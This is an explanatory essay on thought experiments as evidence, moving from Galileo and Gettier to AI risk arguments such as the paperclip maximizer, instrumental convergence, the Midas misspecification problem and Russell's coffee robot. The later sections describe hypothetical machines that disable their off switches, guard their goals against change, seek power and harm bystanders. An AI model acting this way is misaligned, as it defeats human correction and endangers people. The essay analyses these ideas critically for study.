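# Thought experiments and intuition pumps as evidence in arguments about AI risk

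## What an imagined case can show

A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to support or refute a claim. Physicists and philosophers have used them for centuries, and they play a large part in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Well-known examples from that debate include a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can keep fetching coffee, and a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. People argue this way partly because much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, and nobody has one to study. Researchers do have large language models, which are AI systems that developers train first to predict human text and then to carry out tasks. How much a story about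 a machine that does not exist should persuade anyone depends on what imagined cases can show in general, and philosophers disagree about that.

The Roman poet Lucretius used a thought experiment to argue that space is infinite. If the universe had an edge, he reasoned, someone could throw a spear at it. If the spear flew through, that was not the edge. If it bounced back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, and that thing must itself be in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) finds in this case the features that most thought experiments share, in that people imagine a situation, let it run, see what happens and draw a conclusion. But Lucretius overlooked a possibility. Mathematicians have since learned to describe spaces that are finite but have no edge. A circle is a one-dimensional example, since a traveller can go round it forever without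 reaching an end, and the universe might be a three-dimensional one. Imagining the spear vividly did not reveal this possibility.

### The name and Mach's theory

Thought experiments are much older than the term for them. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced the term into philosophy in 1811, according to *Thought Experiments* (Stuart, Fehige and Brown), though philosophers paid little attention to the subject until the 1980s. Many writers credit the term to the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, a mistake that *Motivating the History of the Philosophy of Thought Experiments* (Stuart and Fehige, 2021) corrects, but Mach's essays of 1897 and 1905 gave the method its first well-known theory. Einstein probably learned the German word, *Gedankenexperiment*, from Mach, and *Introduction* (Helms, 2025) credits Einstein's use of it with making it popular.

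Mach thought that imagined experiments work because people have a great store of "instinctive knowledge" from past experience, much of which they have never put into words. His favourite illustration came from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin. A chain lies draped over two frictionless slopes that meet at a ridge. Most people cannot say whether it will slide to one side, slide to the other, or stay put. Adding links underneath turns the chain into a closed loop. If the loop began to slide, it would go on sliding forever, because every position looks the same as the last, and people know from experience that perpetual motion does not happen. So the loop stays still, and the original chain must have been in balance too.

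On this account, an imagined case is only as reliable as the experience behind it. People have handled chains and weights all their lives, but their instincts about minds come from other people and animals. How well those instincts apply to a superintelligence is an open question.

### Galileo's falling bodies

Philosophers have argued most about a case that Galileo published in his *Discorsi* of 1638. It targets Aristotle's doctrine that heavy things fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. According to the doctrine, a heavy cannon ball falls faster than a light musket ball. If the two are tied together, the pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster than the cannon ball. But the slower musket ball should also act as a drag, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball. Aristotle's doctrine therefore contradicts itself. The contradiction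 disappears if everything falls at the same speed, so Galileo seems to have found out how bodies fall without dropping any.

In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown accepts that appearance. He holds that the case gives *a priori* knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that does not rest on the senses. His first reason is that no new observations were needed to get from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's. His second is that the result is not just a truth of logic, since bodies might have fallen according to their colour, red ones faster than blue. Galileo's trick would fail in that world, because tying two red balls together does not make a redder ball. To explain how such knowledge is possible, Brown borrows from the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that mathematicians perceive abstract objects with something like a mind's eye. If laws of nature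 are also abstract, as some philosophers hold, people might perceive a few of them in the same way. Brown adds that this kind of perception can err, as ordinary sight can.

John Norton defends the opposite position, the argument view, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*. On this view, a thought experiment is an argument in story form and is worth as much as its premises and inferences. Norton holds that pure thought cannot produce knowledge of the world. It can only transform what people already know, and argument is the one way he knows to do that while preserving truth. His claim about justification is that one can rewrite any thought experiment as an argument, and that its outcome deserves belief only so far as that argument supports it. His claim about psychology is that people who run a thought experiment are running through an argument with some of the premises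 unspoken. He allows that a cautious reader might accept the first claim and leave the second to psychologists.

*The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) revisits Norton's 1996 reconstruction of Galileo's story as an argument. Brown and Norton agree that the first half refutes Aristotle by deducing a contradiction. On Norton's reconstruction, the second half needs the unstated premise that a falling body's speed depends only on its weight. Speed cannot increase with weight, for the reason Galileo gave. It cannot decrease with weight either, because the tied pair, as the heaviest of the three, would then have to be the slowest, even though the faster musket ball should speed it up. Weight therefore makes no difference to speed, and since the premise rules out any other factor, all bodies fall at the same speed.

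The conclusion does not follow without the premise, and the best evidence for this is Galileo's own work. He had already used the tied bodies in *De Motu*, an unpublished manuscript from around 1590, where he went on to hold that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their specific weight (their weight for a given volume), so that a gold ball would fall faster than a silver one. He concluded that specific weight makes no difference in a vacuum only later, in the *Discorsi*, with the help of further arguments. The thought experiment is therefore consistent with two incompatible laws of fall. El Skaf points out that Galileo restricted it in both works to bodies of the same material, a detail that most philosophers omit when they retell it.

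Air resistance is a further problem for Galileo's argument. El Skaf reports David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg's analysis of two lead spheres of different sizes. If the spheres are tied side by side, their final speed through the air lies between their separate speeds, as Galileo's reasoning requires. But if they are melted into a single ball, it falls faster than either did because it has less surface for its weight. In that version, even the refutation of Aristotle fails. El Skaf concludes only that the thought experiment rules out absolute weight as a cause of differences in speed, and that Galileo needed the rest of his book to establish the law. This conclusion fits Norton's account of the second half better than Brown's.

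### Objections and replies

Norton's chief objection to Brown starts from the fact that thought experiments come in contradictory pairs. One of his examples is a helicopter rotor, whose lift equals the mass of air it pushes down each second times the speed of that air, or *mv*. Doubling the radius quadruples the area the rotor sweeps, so at the same rate of turning the lift would be 4*mv*. Halving the rate of turning then halves both the speed of the air and the mass moved each second, which gives 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, the original lift. Repeating these steps without end leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still yet keeps the helicopter up. But it is just as natural to reason that a motionless rotor gives no lift and that doubling its size changes nothing, so an infinite motionless rotor gives no lift either.

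On the argument view, one of the two must contain a false premise or a bad inference, and Norton says the first wrongly assumes that the endless doubling ends in a physically possible system. He argues that if people were perceiving laws with the mind's eye, they could not tell the true perception from the false one. Brown replies that people rightly trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works. Norton responds that people had always known roughly when eyesight fails, such as in the dark or with one eye shut, and that nobody has comparable rules for perceiving laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such rules might be found, starting with the observation that drunk or inattentive people intuit badly, but this is little help in deciding which half of the rotor pair to believe.

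Brown objects to Norton that successfully reconstructing a thought experiment as an argument does not show that people were using that argument in the first place. People judge which of two others is bigger by looking at their shapes. Even if someone proved that the bigger person always has more molecules, it would not follow that anyone had been counting molecules. Norton answers that the coincidence needs explaining. If imagination were a separate source of knowledge, it would be strange for it to reach exactly as far as argument does. He compares this to a clairvoyant whose revelations all turn out to be in the school yearbook.

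Brown's analogy seriously weakens Norton's psychological claim, and I would not expect the yearbook to persuade a psychologist. But it leaves his claim about justification intact, and that is the claim that matters for weighing a disputed case. Two people who imagine the same machine and reach opposite verdicts have to look for the premise on which they differ, because imagining the machine harder won't settle the disagreement.

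### Positions in between

Most philosophers take a position between Brown's and Norton's. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in 1964 that a thought experiment teaches scientists about their own concepts. Some of Galileo's cases forced followers of Aristotle to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, which they had treated as the same thing. Tamar Gendler argues similarly in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998) that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information would not. Norton responds that plain arguments reorganize concepts too. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is an argument, and it forced mathematicians to revise their concept of a set.

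Drawing on cognitive science, Nancy Nersessian argues that people use the written story as instructions for building a mental model of the situation, which they then run much as an engineer runs a scale model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this approach has the most followers. Its difficulty is that people can run false models just as easily. Norton imagines an electric motor that drives a generator, which feeds its current back to the motor while a meter shows surplus power. The scene is easy to picture, but it breaks the law of conservation of energy.

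### Possibility claims and forecasts

In a 1992 book, Roy Sorensen treats thought experiments as experiments that nobody carries out, and sorts them by the kind of statement they refute. Some challenge a claim that something is necessary, by describing a possible case that the claim rules out. Others challenge a claim that something is possible, by showing that things that seemed compatible are not. An example of the second kind is the puzzle of whether an omnipotent God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift.

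The standard example of an attack on necessity is Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument against the view that a justified true belief always counts as knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief was true and well supported, but few philosophers would call it knowledge.

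Gettier's counterexample does not depend on how often job applicants carry exactly ten coins. He was attacking a view about what must always be so, and one coherent exception refutes it, however rare. His case supports a possibility claim, which says that something could happen. A forecast says that something is likely, and it needs a different kind of evidence: how often the conditions arise, what would bring them about, and what might prevent them. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026), which adopts Norton's argument view for research on how people use computers, makes this point about method: the person designing a thought experiment picks the scenario that brings out the relevant features, regardless of how likely it is.

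One coherent description of an intelligent machine with a worthless goal refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must have decent goals. The refutation holds even if no one ever builds such a machine, but the description gives no reason to expect that anyone will.

An imagined case can be coherent and still leave out the background needed to judge it. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made this complaint in 1988 about her colleagues' personal identity cases, in which people split like amoebas. She wanted thought experiments to respect the known laws of nature, and she rejected any that feature computers as persons. This is too strict as a general rule, because physicists learn something by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had followed an inverse cube law. Her complaint about missing background is harder to dismiss. Warnings about AI concern machines that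 people could build, and a machine that is easy to imagine may still be impossible to build.

### Intuition pumps

Daniel Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a story about a man who answers in Chinese without understanding it. An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to produce a strong intuitive judgment, whether or not that judgment is sound. Dennett built many himself and did not mean the phrase purely as an insult. But he warned that they are "often abused, though seldom deliberately", and he suspected that many of them rely on naive everyday concepts that science may overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this charge too sweeping. Galileo used everyday experience to derive a principle of relativity that physicists still use, by asking what a passenger below deck on a smoothly sailing ship would notice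 while walking about or tossing a ball.

Dennett's remedy, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was "turning the knobs", which means changing the details of a story one at a time to see which of them the verdict depends on. He applied it to Frank Jackson's case of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she first sees a red tomato, most people feel that she learns what red looks like, and Jackson inferred that the physical facts are not all the facts. In Dennett's version, someone shows Mary a bright blue banana, and she at once objects that it is a trick, because bananas are yellow and her complete knowledge lets her recognize the blue. If someone with *all* the physical facts would react this way, readers of the original had probably pictured a woman who merely knows a great deal. Many philosophers still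 side with Jackson, but they now have to defend a premise about what complete knowledge would include.

Varying the details also shows which ones matter in Galileo's case of the falling balls. The balls can be yellow or blue, or weigh 12 and 6 kilograms instead of 8 and 4, and the conclusion still follows. If one is gold and the other wood, or one is beaten into a thin leaf, it no longer follows without further argument. El Skaf uses these details against Norton, who had called the particulars of a thought experiment irrelevant to its conclusion. The better lesson may be that some particulars are unstated premises, and that varying the details is a practical way to find them.

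### Whose verdict?

People may not agree in their verdicts on a case to begin with. Experimental philosophers test whether they do by surveying ordinary people about philosophers' cases. In an early and much-cited study, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American university students a variant of Gettier's case. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Among students of Western background, 17 of 66 (26%) answered that he really knows, compared with 13 of 23 (57%) among students of East Asian background and 14 of 23 (61%) among those of South Asian background.

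The finding that verdicts on the car case depend on where a person's family comes from has not held up, and two of the groups tested were tiny. Such a dependence would make the verdicts look like poor evidence about knowledge. Hamid Seyedsayamdost, and separately Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, repeated the case in 2015 papers and did not find the difference. Edouard Machery and colleagues, in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found that people in all four countries tended to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Some other differences have held up better, including one between American and Chinese respondents over whom a proper name refers to. Stich himself, writing with Kevin Tobia in 2018, still listed many verdicts that vary between groups, but judged it "much too strong" to reject intuitions as evidence altogether.

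Another defence does not depend on the survey results. Timothy Williamson has urged philosophers to stop talking about intuition, and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), argues that the best-known cases never relied on it. Gettier gave a reason why Smith lacks knowledge: the belief is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, but Smith formed it by counting the coins in Jones's. A survey cannot refute that reason. This position is close to Norton's, though it comes from philosophy rather than physics. But reasons have to stop somewhere. Someone who asks why a lucky match of coins should rule out knowledge will sooner or later be told that it just seems to, and then the spread of opinion among competent judges counts as evidence again.

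## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It destroys humanity because people and their planet are useful raw material. The scenario is probably the best-known thought experiment about the dangers of AI. Several versions differ in how the machine got its goal and in how many paperclips it is meant to make.

### The versions

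The earliest known mention is in a message Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, on 11 March 2003. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), referred in passing to a pure computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He did not explain where its goal came from. He believes he described the idea more fully in an older message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to whoever found it, but apparently no one did.

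The philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). They first appear in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom wrote that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that one could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. He did not say there how anyone would come to build such a mind. Later in the paper, he described a well-meaning team of programmers who make a "big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

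Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that limiting the number of paperclips may not solve the problem. It describes a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million. The machine makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memory is accurate. Another check always raises the probability of success a little, and the machine has no other goal, so it never stops checking and keeps converting matter into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom had already sketched this in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), with a target of 32 paperclips. The footnote specifies that the machine keeps checking only if it doesn't have to give up anything it values, a condition that popular retellings tend to omit.

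Dennett recommended "turning the knobs" of a thought experiment, which means varying its details to see which ones matter. Changing the number of paperclips doesn't affect the conclusion, and neither does replacing paperclips with digits of pi. Adding a deadline does, because a machine whose only goal is to have a million paperclips by midnight gains nothing by checking them the next morning, although it might still seize a great deal before midnight. Adding a second goal that conflicts with using up the planet also matters.

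### A wrong goal or a goal nobody chose

In Bostrom's story of the design mistake, the machine pursues the goal its programmers gave it, but they chose the wrong one. Yudkowsky has since said that in the version he had in mind, the programmers try to give the machine some other goal, but training produces one that nobody chose and that looks random to humans. That goal happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, a reference page on a website for AI safety researchers, now uses "squiggle" in place of "paperclip" because so many readers pictured a factory machine ordered to make paperclips. Researchers call choosing the wrong goal a failure of outer alignment, and failing to get the chosen goal into the machine a failure of inner alignment.

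Yudkowsky's 2003 message is too short to show which of these he meant at the time, and an older LessWrong Wiki page, *Paperclip maximizer*, credited Bostrom with the first description. The dispute matters mainly because the two failures call for different remedies. Specifying the goal more carefully would help prevent Bostrom's mistake but would not fix Yudkowsky's machine, whose programmers may have specified their goal perfectly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) treats inner alignment as the more basic difficulty, arguing that a badly specified goal can only cause trouble once developers know how to make an AI pursue the goal they specify.

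The usual support for Yudkowsky's version is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people do not treat having descendants as their overriding goal, and many use contraception. MIRI makes the same argument about food. A taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to good nutrition, but it stopped doing so when they invented junk food. In both cases, natural selection favoured something simple and exact, but the minds it produced had stand-in motives that stopped leading to that result in new surroundings.

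AI researchers have produced the same effect on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program trained to open chests with keys. The program also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another program learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and in a new setting it cut down the whole forest.

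The main objection to the analogy is that developers have far more control than natural selection does. They can test a model in unfamiliar situations and retrain it, whereas natural selection had no way to correct for contraception in advance. MIRI grants that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find the simplest workable solution first and then build on it. Thorstad points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and argues that the range of such errors narrows as developers train systems on more varied situations. The analogy does show that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Only work on machines trained by people who are watching for this gap can settle how large it would be in them.

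### The argument inside the story

On the argument view, the story is worth as much as its premises. It has four:

1. *Orthogonality.* Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. *Instrumental convergence.* Agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation.
3. *A single goal without limit.* The machine has one final goal, and nothing else it values ever outweighs a little more progress towards it.
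4. *Overwhelming power.* No person, institution or rival machine can stop it.

If all four are true of a machine whose goal doesn't take people into account, it will use up what people need to live, without malice.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and his case for the orthogonality thesis is that such skill can serve any end. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could plan the rest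 of his life brilliantly. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to what is logically possible. He does not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

The argument for instrumental convergence is that an agent, whatever its goal, is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more resources. Bostrom adds that humans are themselves physical resources and might also be threats.

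The single-goal premise has weaker support. Bostrom observed in 2003 that humans have so many competing drives that they may have no top goal at all. He thought a superintelligence might be different, and he recommended building one with an explicit top goal, because a machine that started out friendly would then have reason to stay friendly. The premise therefore began partly as a design proposal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against it on the grounds that an agent needs many values to stay flexible in an unpredictable world, so a truly intelligent machine would not sacrifice everything to one of them. But a machine that valued paperclips, staples and digits of pi would still have reason to use up the Earth. Its other values protect people only if at least one of them conflicts with doing so.

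Bostrom reasoned that better planning and newly invented technology would make the first superintelligence very powerful and quite possibly unrivalled. MIRI compares it to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week, though MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. Bostrom's 2012 paper makes an exception when a machine has equally powerful competitors, because acquiring more resources may then not be worthwhile.

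### From a possibility to a forecast

By itself the story supports only the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, but many writers have wanted to draw a forecast from it. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein identify the assumption writers usually rely on to get one. The classic arguments treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. Orthogonality does not justify this assumption, because a machine could have any goal without every goal being equally likely, just as a chef who can cook any dish is not equally likely to put every dish on the menu.

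A proper forecast has to state its further premises. Thorstad sets out a well-known list by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, covering the period up to 2070. The premises are that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, with strong incentives to do it; that agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than agents with the right ones, yet still attractive enough to deploy; and that some of these agents will seek power over people and end up disempowering humanity altogether, which will be a catastrophe. The paperclip story illustrates the later premises but offers no evidence for the earlier ones.

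Multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes cannot replace evidence that the probability is worth taking seriously. The same arithmetic would oblige people to hand their wallets to any mugger who promised a large enough reward from another dimension, and the mugger can always name a bigger reward. This case is known as Pascal's mugging, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* lists it among Bostrom's cleverest arguments.

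The writer Erik J. Larson argued in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026) that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about people's own intuitions and fears. That may well explain why the paperclip maximizer became famous when a bare list of its premises would not have. But a frightening premise can still be true, and a critic who wants to reject the conclusion has to say which of the four premises is false.

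### Understanding and caring

Many people object that the story makes the machine both brilliant and stupid, since anything clever enough to conquer the Earth would surely realize that nobody wanted this many paperclips. The standard reply is that it might realize this and not care. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts the point in Hume's terms: a machine uses its intelligence to achieve its goals, and intelligence gives it no reason to conclude that those goals are pointless. The machine would also have a reason to keep its goal, because it judges everything by the number of paperclips, and changing the goal would lead to fewer.

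This reply answers the objection logically, but language models have made the objection harder to dismiss as a point about engineering. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more powerful machine would act, but the exchange shows that developers no longer have to express a goal as a crude formula and hope that it covers everything.

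The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's writers had long stressed that human values are complex and very hard to specify. Barnett argued that specifying them had turned out to be easier than those writers had suggested, because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person. He asked readers not to interpret this as a claim that MIRI expected AI systems to fail to understand values, but many still did.

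Nate Soares of MIRI answered that the evidence had not surprised him. Before GPT-4 existed, he had predicted that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. MIRI thinks the hard part is getting a machine to act on the right values, and a system can pass an ethics test without having them. Some of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's writers often mean what people would want after much longer and better reflection.

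Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls this less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behaviour generalizes to new situations, as other things models learn do. He adds that smarter systems may still be harder to align. His argument counts against the version of the story in which programmers cannot put their wishes into a usable form. It does little to weaken Yudkowsky's version, which does not depend on the machine being ignorant of what people want.

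### Would it seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not trying to become one, because he doesn't think it is worth the time and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first.

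Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires, which he represents as functions that assign a number to every way the world could be. Sia has a bias if, when she faces *n* options, she is more likely than 1 in *n* to choose a particular kind. He finds three biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her current desires, and to choose what will give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

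Critics reply that Gallow's results about one-off decisions miss the point, because resources and survival matter for what an agent can do with them later. But he also analyses sequences of decisions, which is where he finds the bias towards keeping options open. A more serious limitation is that he draws the agent's desires at random. Random desires favour poverty as often as wealth, whereas developers train machines for tasks in which resources usually help, so the results may understate how far real machines would converge. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author also dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

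Thorstad argues that the degree of power-seeking also matters. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, because people also care about other things. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that machines would seek power single-mindedly, even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care somewhat about the welfare of foreigners.

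The reply is that people and countries already care about others, while the paperclip maximizer by definition does not. This answers the objection, but any forecast based on the story then depends on the claim that training will leave such concern out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may predict little, because one often cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the kind of machine that the overwhelming-power premise describes.

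### Are language models maximizers?

Salib and Goldstein argue that the AI systems built so far do not resemble the paperclip maximizer. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so their goals are roughly human, and up to 2025 their reasoning had improved greatly without making them maximizers of anything. They find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips.

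Salib and Goldstein warn, however, that a further phase of training may pull models away from humanlike goals. Developers now use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. A similar method produced the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose strategies can look alien to human players. MIRI expects this training to also make models more persistent, since a system that keeps working around obstacles earns more reward on long and difficult tasks. It reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 already acted more tenaciously than its predecessors.

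Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to the difference between a maximizer and a muddle. A machine with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a muddled one should fail in different ways. The researchers gave models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

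Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is C and a model always answers B, its error is all bias. If it answers A, then C, then D, much of its error is variance. The share of the error that comes from variance, which the paper calls error-incoherence, runs from 0, when the error is all bias, to 1, when it is all variance.

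They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

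In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This comes closer to the paperclip story, because the models were learning to pursue a single goal. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim at sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The team concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

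These results count against the single-goal premise as a description of 2025 models, and they give some reason to doubt that greater capability alone will make it true. They do not measure danger, since the larger models made fewer errors overall and an erratic machine can still do great harm. Engineers can also reduce variance. Averaging several answers to a question cut it in proportion to the number of answers, although a machine that acts in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

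The experiments provide the least evidence about Bostrom's design mistake, because the tasks had clear right answers and the researchers believe the goals used in training were not meaningfully wrong. They worry that if those goals were wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models became more capable, because the models would pursue the mistaken goal more accurately and make fewer other errors.

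## The coffee-fetching robot and King Midas

In Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. His food, drink and family turn to gold too, and he dies hungry and miserable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, uses the story to explain how a machine could do great harm by following its instructions exactly. His other well-known example is a robot that disables its off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Researchers have modeled both stories mathematically, which makes it easier to see when such a machine would be dangerous.

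### Getting exactly what you ask for

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a stated objective. Russell (2014) claims in *Of myths and moonshine* that when the objective mentions only some of the variables an outcome depends on, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas, the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, and the sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. Each story involves a misspecified goal, meaning a stated objective that leaves out something its author cares about.

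In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan argue that Midas's wish went wrong because he could not list in advance every restriction it needed, not because the gods cheated him. They argue that people who give tasks to AI systems can't list every restriction either. A reader commented that Midas could have wished for only the rocks he touched to turn to gold. That wish would have let him eat, but he would have had to foresee the problem with food before making it, and users have to foresee more such problems as machines become able to do more.

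To see how the damage happens, suppose someone has 100 units of effort to divide between two things, *a* and *b*. The true value of the result is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either thing adds less than the one before. A machine is told to maximize *a* alone.

| Effort on *a* | Effort on *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
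| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the machine starts at the top row, its work helps at first, and anyone checking on it would be pleased. After the even split it does harm, mostly in the last ten units. A machine that stopped at 90 would do much less damage, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting how hard a machine optimizes for this kind of reason. The example also depends on the square roots, because maximizing *a* would do no harm if the true value were *a* + *b*.

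Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person values several features of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is always better for the person but uses up more of the available resources. If the robot reaches the highest possible score, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, and score higher.

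A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. In the square-root example, *b* cannot go below zero, so the loss can never exceed 4.1, however hard the machine optimizes. The Midas story similarly takes for granted that the wish left out something he could not live without.

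Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Under the limit set on the four together, the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. Maximizing only the sum of revenue and engagement lowers the total to about 14.

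They also study two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted feature as it found it, but that is hard when nobody has a list of them. Alternatively, a person could keep watching the robot and regularly change its objective or switch it off. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. It also requires a robot that lets people correct it, unlike the one in the coffee story.

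### The coffee robot

In a 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell popularized the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. The robot works out that someone might switch it off on the way, so it disables its off switch. It may also taser the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfere. It protects itself because staying on helps it achieve its goal, not because anyone gave it a survival instinct. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts the same behavior for almost any goal.

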